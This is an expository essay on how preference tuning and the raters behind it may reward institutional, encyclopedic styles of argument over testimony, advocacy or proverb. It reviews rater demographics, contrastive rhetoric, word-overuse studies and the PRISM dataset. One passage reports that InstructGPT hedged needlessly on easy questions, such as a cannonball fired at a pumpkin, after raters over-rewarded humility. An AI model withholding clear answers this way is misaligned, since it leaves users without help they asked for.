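# Whose Rhetorical Norms Preference Tuning Encodes as Helpful and Trustworthy

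## Preference tuning and the styles of argument it can reward

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Raters, who are either people or models standing in for people, judge which of two or more answers to the same question is better, and the chat model learns from those judgments. Raters see whole answers, so each judgment covers accuracy, tone, layout and manner of arguing together.

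A rhetorical norm is a shared expectation about how a claim should be voiced, ordered and supported to deserve belief. In an encyclopedia, readers expect an impersonal voice, some balance between the sides of a dispute, and a reference to an official body or an expert. At a public meeting, the same people may give more credit to a neighbour who saw what happened. If most raters hold the same norm, preference tuning could teach a model to follow it whenever it tries to be helpful and trustworthy. Institutional style, the impersonal, balanced, formally organised prose of encyclopedias and official reports, is the usual candidate. Whether preference tuning favours it depends partly on what the other stages of training do.

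### From base model to chat assistant

Training starts with a base model, a large network that has learned from a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, to predict what comes next. If someone asks it "Is the factory making people on my street ill?", it may continue with another question, a paragraph of local news or a forum argument, because all of these follow such sentences online.

Developers then train the model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) write in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that this step is usually meant to make the model follow instructions instead of merely continuing the text. Preference tuning follows. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe was standard around the launch of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 example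 answers, comparisons on roughly 33,000 prompts, and a last round of training on roughly 31,000 prompts.

In that recipe, the comparisons train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The chat model then answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty limits how far the chat model can drift from the starting model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback need not be human. GPT-4 supplied the judgments for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues tested.

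Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of preference data but trains the chat model on it directly, without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model's probabilities.

Raters can express a preference only among the styles of argument they are shown. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean et al., 2023), a survey of 95 papers, found that raters usually choose between two outputs, occasionally among as many as nine, and mostly cannot say that none is good. As Lambert points out, the winning answer is only better than the alternatives shown. Developers also prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. If a model always answers the factory question with a tidy summary after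 supervised fine-tuning, raters will choose between two tidy summaries and never see a resident's story. The preference data then leave in place a style that an earlier stage of training had already settled.

Raters' preferences can also reach a model through the example answers it imitates, before its own preference tuning begins. Tülu 3, a fully published training recipe, uses about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Lambert reports that most of the example answers came from other models, including GPT-4o. GPT-4o had already been through preference tuning, so its answers can pass on the tastes of the raters who judged it.

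The effects of each training stage are even harder to separate in more recent recipes. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, both from 2026, each merge nine or more specialist models into one, and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude run many rounds of training without publishing the full details. Outsiders can describe the style of these systems but can rarely say which stage produced it.

### The Bradley-Terry score

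To turn choices into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace to the matching of players in games. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the probability of a win depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

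Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices. Rearranging the formula shows that the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer answer A, r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 70 raters in 100 prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. A 60/40 split gives 0.41, a 90/10 split gives 2.20, and an even split gives zero. Only the gaps are meaningful, because adding five points to every score would not change any prediction.

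A single score per answer cannot distinguish a divided public from a mild preference that everyone shares. A gap of 0.85 between two answers might come from 70 people who always prefer A and 30 who always prefer B, or from 100 people who each pick A seven times in ten. Training can also discard how strongly raters felt. Anthropic's early raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the reward model's training used only which answer won. And because the score applies to the whole answer, it doesn't show which feature produced it.

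Sun and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a model built for games is suited to scoring answers. Chess players face many opponents, while raters may compare an answer with only one other. The method still works well enough in practice that developers keep using it, and training a language model against the scores can turn a 70/30 split among raters into a far more lopsided split in what the language model writes.

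### Dialect, register, form and source

Suppose someone asks whether a factory is making the people who live near it ill. Here are four invented answers.

- An encyclopedic summary: "Monitoring near the plant has found solvent levels below the legal limit. Two studies of similar sites report raised rates of asthma, and a third does not. The health department has not established a cause."
- A resident's account: "I've lived across from that plant nineteen years. My boy's chest was fine until they put on the night shift. Sundays, when it shuts, he breathes easy."
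- A campaigner's appeal: "The company has had its chance. The council must stop the solvent line until independent tests are in, and every household should come on Thursday to say so."
- An argument from proverb and communal precedent: "Who lives upstream answers for the water. When the tannery fouled the well, the families met and the tanner moved his pits. The factory stands where the tannery stood."

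The answers can differ in at least four largely unrelated ways, so calling the summary "standard" and the others nonstandard doesn't fully describe the differences.

A dialect is the variety of a language that belongs to a region or community. Examples include Standard American English, which US schools and offices treat as correct, and African American Language (AAL), which has its own consistent grammar. A register is the variety suited to a situation, such as a formal report or casual talk, and speakers of every dialect have several. Form of argument is how an answer tries to persuade, whether by summary, story, demand, or proverb and precedent. Type of source is whether a claim rests on the word of an institution or an individual.

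Any of these kinds of argument can be made in any dialect or register. The resident could tell the same story in an affidavit, in formal Standard American English, and it would still be testimony, a claim resting on the speaker's own experience. A doctor could summarise the medical literature in AAL. The campaigner could quote the health department in every line and still be engaged in advocacy, which is argument that openly takes a side and asks for action. Common-law judges argue from precedent in highly institutional prose. So evidence that a reward model scores AAL lower doesn't show that it scores testimony lower, and a model that readily tells stories may tell all of them in one dialect.

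In ordinary writing, though, the four differences tend to occur together, and the content tends to differ too. A rater who prefers the summary to the resident's account may dislike the contractions, the story, or the reliance on one witness. The rater may also prefer the summary because it mentions three studies and the resident mentions none, which is hardly a prejudice about style. Type of source is the hardest of the four to separate from content, because who vouches for a claim is part of the evidence for it, and philosophers disagree about how much a speaker's word should count by itself.

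### Contrastive rhetoric and its critics

The idea that people from different places argue in different forms is much older than chat models. Contrastive rhetoric, the study of how writing traditions organise argument, began with *Cultural Thought Patterns in Inter-Cultural Education* (1966), by the applied linguist Robert Kaplan. Kaplan wanted to know why foreign students with sound grammar kept getting papers back with comments such as "Lacks organization". He argued that the students followed a sequence of thought that their American readers did not expect.

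Kaplan examined about 600 student compositions and sketched five patterns, each with a small diagram. In his scheme, the English expository paragraph runs in a straight line, either from a topic sentence to subdivisions and examples or from examples to a general statement. Arabic and other Semitic writing builds on parallel clauses, "Oriental" writing circles its subject without addressing it directly, and writing in Romance languages and Russian allows digression.

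Some of the evidence was thin. Of the 598 compositions, 381 came from Asian students, and 135 of those students were Japanese, yet a footnote restricts the "Oriental" pattern to Chinese and Korean. Kaplan set aside the only composition by a Russian speaker and illustrated the Russian pattern with one translated passage of political journalism. The student examples he printed were class exercises by people still learning English, which makes it hard to tell whether they show a different logic or limited English. Kaplan recognized some of these problems. He conceded that the Korean student he quoted had weaker English than the Arabic speakers, described the diagrams as superficial, and observed that Ezra Pound wrote in circles and William Faulkner digressed wildly.

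Connor (2002), in *New Directions in Contrastive Rhetoric*, reviews harsher criticisms: that the scheme privileged native English writers, that teachers were using it to label students by first language, and that it divided East from West and ranked Western writing higher. Later studies also cast doubt on the diagrams. Zhu found that 20 sales letters from the People's Republic of China developed in a straight line. Scollon and Scollon compared coverage of one news story in 14 newspapers from Hong Kong and mainland China, and found the same range of structures in Chinese and in English.

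Ulla Connor agreed that conventions differ, but argued that a writer's schooling, discipline and genre shape a text along with national culture. In her view, Kaplan's straight line may well capture what English speakers regard as coherent, whether or not they write that way. This part of the field bears most directly on preference tuning, because raters are readers, and preference data record what they expect.

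Connor's work on grant proposals shows how the choice of style can depend on who the readers are. She and her colleagues taught Finnish scientists to write in an Anglo-American style for European Union grants and to follow Finnish expectations for Finnish agencies. But the reviewers in Brussels came from every member state and had many first languages, and Connor suspected that a mixed "Eurorhetoric" was emerging to suit them.

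By 2005 she preferred the name "intercultural rhetoric". In an interview with Moreno and Suárez (2005), *From contrastive to intercultural rhetoric*, she explained that contrast alone encourages stereotyping and can make one language look inferior to another, whereas people who write to each other across cultures adapt to one another.

Some of the differences survived the criticism. The translation scholar Hatim, whose work Connor discusses, accepted that argument in Arabic often states a thesis, supports it and concludes, while Western argument more often sets out an opposing thesis in order to rebut it. He held that the Arabic form is no less logical, and he traced it to social and political circumstances rather than to the language. If he is right, the balance in an encyclopedic summary is only one convention for arguing well. Connor also cites the journalist Oriana Fallaci's interview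 with Ayatollah Khomeini, in which Fallaci argued from verifiable facts and Khomeini answered from the words of God and the Prophet. The two differed in both form of argument and type of source. None of this justifies treating the tannery answer as a sample of how Africans or Asians reason. Anyone can argue from proverb and precedent, though some communities of readers give these forms more credit than others do.

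### What would show that preference tuning favours one norm

For preference tuning to encode a rhetorical norm, raters, or the reward model trained on their choices, would have to prefer that norm even when the content of the answers is the same. The model would also have to favor the norm more after preference tuning than before it.

Researchers in intercultural rhetoric have had to solve a version of the first problem. In *From Contrastive to Intercultural Rhetoric* (Moreno and Burgess, 2026), Ana Moreno describes comparing how social scientists promote their research in English and in Spanish journals. She first paired the articles by type of study, field, period and topic, so that the effects of these factors would not be mistaken for cultural differences. The Spanish articles were less directly promotional overall, although they contained more statements of contribution.

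The factory question could be tested with the same care. An experimenter would fix a list of facts (the monitor reading, the boy's symptoms, the quiet Sundays, the lack of an official finding), write them up in all four forms at similar length and in one dialect, and have raters compare the versions. Suppose raters had preferred the original summary to the original story 70/30. If the matched summary still wins 70/30, the 0.85 gap is unchanged and content was not the cause. If the split falls to 50/50, raters had been rewarding the facts. A 60/40 split would leave a gap of 0.41, roughly half the original. This method can't isolate the effect of source type, because changing "the health department found" to "I saw" changes the evidence as well as the style. An experiment can at most test whether raters discount the individual's word more than a difference in reliability would justify.

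For the second condition, researchers need the same model saved at each stage. Ryan and colleagues ran such a comparison on dialect, using transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The models had to guess the word from the hints. Base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers, at around 5% correct for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. In one version of Mistral, supervised fine-tuning then raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference tuning changed accuracy much less. It gave Zephyr a further significant gain on American English and made no significant difference to Starling. Researchers who tested only the finished chat models could easily have blamed preference tuning for a gap that came mostly from supervised fine-tuning. However, the game measures how well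 a model understands a dialect, so it does not directly show which forms of argument preference tuning rewards.

Lambert prints two answers to a request to explain RLHF, one from a version of Tülu 3 saved after supervised fine-tuning and the other from a version saved after DPO. The first answer is four paragraphs of impersonal prose. The second gives similar information at greater length, with numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. On this prompt, the model wrote in an encyclopedic voice before preference tuning, and DPO added formatting and length. This is a single example, and a request for a definition was unlikely to prompt a personal story.

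A chat model does not necessarily inherit the biases of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues gave the Starling reward model opinionated questions about countries from the forum r/AskReddit, and it rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. The chat model trained with its scores did not seem to share this bias.

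## Who rates the answers and what they are told to reward

Preference data records the preferences of particular people who are paid to rate answers, and the early systems used very few of them. Developers published more about those early raters than they do about raters today, so the best-documented raters helped train models that are now obsolete.

### The early rater pools

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a team of about 40 contractors recruited through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. More than 96% of the data was in English. Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey, in which 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. About nine in ten had a university degree, and about three-quarters were under 35. These figures are rough because, with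 so few replies, one person moves a figure by five points. Still, they count against the simplest version of the complaint, that mostly American raters taught the model to write like them.

Other pools were more American. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that its raters came from a range of countries but were "more likely to be White and American". For *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, OpenAI used 56 contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. The five most active supplied around half the data. Anthropic recruited US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and added others from Upwork. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 workers had produced about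 80% of the data by the time the company chose which workers to keep. Anthropic also tried an international pool and judged its work considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

Both companies chose raters partly for their writing. Anthropic's researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they picked workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. OpenAI graded candidates on sample answers to sensitive prompts and checked how often they ranked outputs as its own researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. A developer's taste could therefore influence the data through the choice of raters, before any rating began.

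It is hard to say how much the screening mattered. OpenAI also hired a second group of raters without the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened raters did. Reward models trained on some raters' choices predicted other raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. So the screening probably didn't result in unusual preferences, although the second group came through the same two hiring channels and may have shared much of the first group's background.

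### Written rules and unwritten ones

OpenAI asked its raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. It told them to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. In the published excerpt of the final evaluation instructions, OpenAI asked for answers that use clear language, don't ramble, and show awareness that "football" and "the president" mean different things in different countries. For borderline cases, it told raters to imagine the answer coming from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you".

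That last instruction is a rhetorical norm, though it may not look like one. Customer assistants are polite and impersonal, and they don't usually talk about their own son's chest. The rating form also had boxes for "expresses opinion" and "expresses moral judgment", and a rater would tick both for the campaigner's appeal about the factory. The reward model learned only from the rankings, so the boxes could affect training only if raters took them as a hint about what a good answer avoids.

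OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility, or admitting what one does not know. InstructGPT then hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin at high speed, it said there were too many unpredictable factors and listed several possible outcomes, though the pumpkin would very likely explode. The InstructGPT paper suggests that raters rewarded hedging too much and that the reward model learned this preference. Nobody tested this explanation, but one line in the rater instructions could plausibly have led to the noncommittal balance that people now associate with chat models.

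OpenAI's excerpt has no rule about dialect, the order of an argument, or how to weigh a first-hand account against an official source. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, the linguist Kingsley Ugwuanyi (2026) writes that developers typically instruct raters to prioritise correctness, accuracy and consistency, and that these criteria promote standard English. In OpenAI's excerpt, accuracy refers to facts, not grammar, so if the company's raters marked down nonstandard English, they probably did so on their own initiative.

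Anthropic left even more to the rater. Its researchers largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, adding only that lying isn't helpful. They did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and they noticed that workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. This suggests that raters credit the appearance of sourcing, a mark of institutional style, for its own sake, but the researchers mention the pattern only in passing and give no count.

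The choice of prompts would also have given a rater who admired advocacy few chances to reward it. Only 7.7% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for opinionated content, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. Most of the prompts came from customers whom OpenAI had admitted from a waitlist that began with its employees' contacts.

### Whether "helpful" names one thing

Open criteria create a problem that adding more raters would not solve. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings express no preference at all. They start from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggests that many had no opinion and supplied one to be cooperative. Other respondents have some basis for choosing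 but form a preference on the spot, from whatever the wording or the order of the options brings to mind.

Raters may also have firm preferences about different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. On the factory question, the first might choose the encyclopedic summary, the second the resident's account and the third the campaigner's appeal, and all three would be following the instructions. A reward model would treat their choices as disagreement about a single quality.

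Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two sets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, to see how much inconsistency matters. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These effects are large, but they concern judgments of harm, and there is no reason to expect the same figures when raters compare two explanations of factory emissions. The researchers accept that raters often have real preferences between two concrete answers, especially when one is clearly better.

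Rhetorical norms may be among a rater's more stable preferences. Someone who learned at school that serious answers are impersonal will probably still prefer impersonal answers next month. As the authors note, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass a consistency check. Filtering out inconsistent raters could therefore make a shared preference for institutional style more dominant in the data.

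### Rules and raters since 2023

Developers have published less about their raters since InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no further information about the raters for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later work. Ordinary users now give feedback too, and *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) counts this as a gain in diversity because people in 193 countries could do so by January 2024. But being able to give feedback doesn't guarantee that it carries weight in the training data. Outsiders cannot break down the raters for the leading systems of 2025 and 2026 by country and education, as OpenAI once did for 19 people.

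Developers have become more open about the style they want. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, told models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant views on disputed topics, particularly those with reliable sources behind them. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks for balanced information and neutral wording on contested political questions, and for professional reticence about personal opinions. Both documents allow for users who want something else, so a campaigner who asks for a one-sided appeal should generally get one. But if a model answers the factory question like an encyclopedia when the user has expressed no preference, that may be partly because its developer asked for that style, and not necessarily because raters preferred it.

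Written rules matter more when models do the rating. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model receives a question, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that better fits the principle. Its choices are then used to train the reward model. At first Anthropic used this method only for harmlessness and kept human ratings for helpfulness. Other developers had GPT-4 judge general quality, as they did for most of the chat models in Ryan and colleagues' dialect test.

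The norms in such ratings come partly from whoever wrote the principle and partly from how the judging model interprets it, which depends on the model's own training and so, indirectly, on people like the 40 contractors. "Helpful" remains just as vague, but InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, while a single model is likely to interpret the word in much the same way across a million comparisons.

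### Nigerian raters and formal English

With so little disclosed, some researchers have tried to infer from a model's prose who rated its answers. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, used the fact that workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access to Remotasks, Scale AI's rating platform, in March 2024. Meta had released LLaMA 2 in July 2023 and released LLaMA 3.1 in July 2024. If Nigerians had rated answers for the first model but not the second, a difference in style might reflect their influence.

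Chooi gave the same prompts to the base and chat versions of both models and counted bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words, in the answers. The comparison texts were about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and a much larger sample of US English. The Jensen-Shannon distance between two sets of bigram frequencies runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they share no bigrams. A model's distance to US English minus its distance to Nigerian English is positive when its answers are closer to Nigerian English, and a larger value means a stronger lean in that direction.

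| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to US English | US minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| LLaMA 2 chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| LLaMA 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| LLaMA 3.1 chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The base models start level. Later training raised LLaMA 2's result by 0.0033 and lowered LLaMA 3.1's by 0.0016. Both chat models ended up further from both kinds of English than their base models were, but LLaMA 2 moved less far from the Nigerian kind. Chooi describes LLaMA 2's shift as a move toward Nigerian English, which is true only in relative terms. Both models' shifts are also very small compared with the distance between the two human corpora, 0.6617.

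The bigrams that linked the Nigerian texts with LLaMA 2's chat version included "it is", "is not", "should be" and "such as". Those that linked the US texts with LLaMA 3.1 included "it's a", "it's not", "i was" and "and then". Chooi infers that LLaMA 2 learned to avoid contractions, as Nigerian writers tend to, and argues that later training does not make every model more formal, because LLaMA 3.1 moved towards contractions.

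These lists may reflect differences between exposition and narrative as much as between Nigerian and US English. "I was" and "and then" are typical of stories, and "such as" and "should be" of explanations. The US corpus includes fiction, and Chooi acknowledges that the two corpora may differ in subject and genre as well as in national style. A difference in genre would still be relevant to institutional style, because it would mean that LLaMA 2's training pushed it towards expository prose, whoever the raters were.

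The link to Nigerian raters is an inference. Chooi thinks it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, partly because Meta later bought 49% of the company. Meta may also have changed its example answers between the two models, and it could have collected some of the LLaMA 3.1 ratings before the platform closed. Chooi proposes a cleaner experiment that would train identical copies of one model, each on ratings from a different English-speaking population.

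The study also raises the broader possibility that raters reward formal English because it marks the writer as educated. Most Nigerians learn English at school and not at home, and Chooi cites research that describes formal English in Nigeria as a sign of learning. But in a survey at the University of Jos, 87% of students used contractions in their writing. Chooi replies that the survey's existence implies a stigma, but this is a weak answer. The idea doesn't depend on raters being Nigerian. OpenAI's raters mostly had degrees, and Anthropic chose Americans who wrote in a sophisticated way. Any of them might take formality as a sign of competence, especially when hurrying through unfamiliar material. Chooi analysed texts and did not observe raters choosing. Showing people the same answer with and without contractions would be a cheap and direct test.

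### Word overuse and the "delve" story

Vocabulary is the only area where researchers have tested the preferences of people like those who rate answers. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 biomedical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base version to 51.4 in the chat version, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for content and length, with many such words in one version and few in the other. They recruited 400 participants, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the raters companies often hire.

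Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. The effect is statistically significant but small, about 0.10 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and it comes from the half of the participants who passed the attention and speed checks. When the version with more of these words included "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. Nobody from Europe or North America took part, so the experiment cannot show that African raters like such words more than other people do. Juzek and Ward leave open whether the preference is due to region, age or the task itself. Raters who skim may treat certain words as a sign of quality.

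It is also unclear which stage of training causes the overuse. The chat version of Llama had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference tuning. Juzek and Ward say that fine-tuning is not known to cause overuse, but Ryan and colleagues found that it accounted for most of the dialect gap, so it can't safely be ruled out. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) have the same problem with six model families in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*. They measure how far a chat model's use of a word exceeds both human use and the base model's, which combines the effects of every training stage after the base model.

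Words near the top of their list include "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial". Many of these are common in scientific writing, and the authors conclude that training exaggerates what is already typical of the genre. Yet in five of the six families, the chat model's overall word use was closer to human writing than the base model's. The order reversed in four families, but only when they counted just nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

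*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the explanation to a rhetorical figure, the emphatic correction "not X but Y", and says rater feedback is probably its decisive source. The paper acknowledges that this is an inference, since its measurements include no base model. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence up to October 2026. It also treats the cause of word overuse as unsettled and reports few comparable measurements of the newest models.

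Corpora give little support to the best-known version of the story, which concerns "delve". In April 2024 Alex Hern wrote in the *Guardian* that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that African workers had passed the habit on to ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched samples of several national varieties of English and found none in which "delve" and similar words were especially common. In a large corpus of online news, Ugwuanyi found "delve into" most often in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana ranked lower. Chooi did find "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian texts as in US ones, but based on only five occurrences. LLaMA 3.1's chat version, which supposedly had no Nigerian raters, used the word 12 times, compared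 with 7 for LLaMA 2's in a sample of similar size.

Juzek and Ward tested 201 people in India for the 2024 paper and found that participants preferred abstracts that did not open with "delve". The researchers suspected that publicity had made people wary of the word, called the experiment inconclusive, and excluded "delve" from the 2025 study because of the backlash. So these experiments cannot show whether raters liked the word before it became notorious. They also don't refute Hern's claim, which was about business English, a genre that news and general corpora mostly miss.

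Ugwuanyi also objects to the story because Hern called it "the final indignity" that African English now sounds like a chatbot. Ugwuanyi takes the phrase to imply that African English is legitimate only if it does not resemble machine language. When the investor Paul Graham wrote in 2024 that "delve" was a sign of ChatGPT, one Nigerian user replied that schools had taught such words for formal writing long before AI. Another user pointed out that people who grow up where English is not the spoken language often favour "written-first" words because they learned English through writing first.

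## What raters in different countries prefer

Since 2023, several groups have published ratings along with the raters' countries, so researchers no longer have to infer raters' tastes from a model's vocabulary. People in the same country often disagreed about which answers were best. The ratings are less informative about which forms of argument people prefer, because raters seldom had more than one form to choose from.

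### Regional and individual differences in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The group included samples matched to the British and American censuses, and they tried to spread the other participants evenly across world regions. The sample still skews White, Western and educated, but it is far more varied than the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT.

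Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chat model. Most then held six conversations, two each about anything they liked, something important to them, and something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message in 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidelines for judging answers, so the ratings don't reflect a developer's written rules.

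In the survey, participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving each an average importance rating of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Their instructions for an ideal model often mentioned professionalism and humanness, two qualities that could lead to quite different answers to the factory question.

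Background had a modest influence on what people discussed. The researchers sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted each one. About 11% of these relationships were significant at the 99% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. People from different backgrounds still often asked the same things, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked. Even when their prompts matched, individuals differed in which answers they preferred.

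Model rankings also varied by region. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of this variation is probably noise, since random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. The rankings also don't show what people liked about each model. Length, lists, line breaks, closing questions, refusals and stock phrases such as "As an AI" together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which uses a language model to infer the principles behind people's choices, looked at the PRISM regional group that favoured Mistral 7B. Those raters appeared to want concise answers, while another regional group often wanted more detail. The samples were too small for the researchers to check these principles on new data.

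Some apparent differences in individual taste come from raters being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated an identical answer to an identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart. They searched only for gaps of at least 15 points, so the count does not give an error rate. Even so, no model came close to being everyone's favorite. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared alongside others.

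### Neutral tone in PRISM and anecdotes on Reddit

The best evidence on the tone PRISM raters preferred comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They trained a small network to break the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each one. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

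In PRISM, a neutral, formal tone that avoided partisan language raised the win rate by 9 percentage points. Asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points, but declining to give any opinion on a controversial subject lowered it by 14. So the raters tended to reward answers that discussed the dispute and stayed balanced. This fairly directly supports the idea that raters favour institutional style, since the group was international and wasn't instructed to prefer it. However, the result pools all participants, so it doesn't show whether the preference was equally strong in, say, Africa and Europe.

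Votes on Reddit, where people write the answers, went the other way. Anecdotes and encouragement in place of practical guidance raised the win rate by 10 points, and informal language raised it by 7. Reddit users may just have different tastes, but the speaker matters too. A reader could reasonably welcome a neighbour's story about a son's bad chest as evidence and reject the same story from a chatbot, which would have made it up. All these figures are correlations, so other differences between the answers may account for part of them.

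### How a narrow menu hides preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that raters express from those that a dataset can measure at all. Suppose a reward model adds β points to an answer's score when the answer rests on testimony. The gap between two scores then includes the term

β × (t_A − t_B)

where t is 1 for an answer that rests on testimony and 0 for one that does not. If every pair consists of two encyclopedic summaries, t_A − t_B is always zero, and the raters' choices fit equally well whether β is 2, 0 or −2. A rater who would have loved the resident's account and one who would have hated it leave the same record. When the reward model later meets such an account, its score depends on what its base model learned and on other features that the account shares with answers raters did see.

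Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when the person wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. To find out what people would choose from a wider range of answers, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each in a local language. One was Llama 3.3's default answer. The researchers generated the other three with a model and curated them by hand so that two represented opposite values and one was balanced.

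Most of the prompts varied one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security, or "survival", to individual self-expression. Each answer scored 0 or 1 if it was at one end of a dimension and 0.5 if it was balanced. A participant's score was the average for the answers they chose. In all five countries, scores clustered around the middle, but substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

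The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models. The answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of the participants' scores. That figure overstates the coverage, because it counts everyone at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions, including people whose preferences were further out than any model's. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. GPT-4o classified the answers, and it was right on 80% to 91% of the hand-labelled ones.

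Developers usually generate the candidate answers for a rating task by sampling a model several times independently, with some randomness. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that a set of four such answers included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Making word choice more random did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

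The paper's solution, negatively correlated sampling, makes an answer less likely if the set already contains one of the same kind. The researchers asked a single model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Of the resulting sets, 60% included a traditional answer and 53% included a survival answer, although the instruction mentioned neither.

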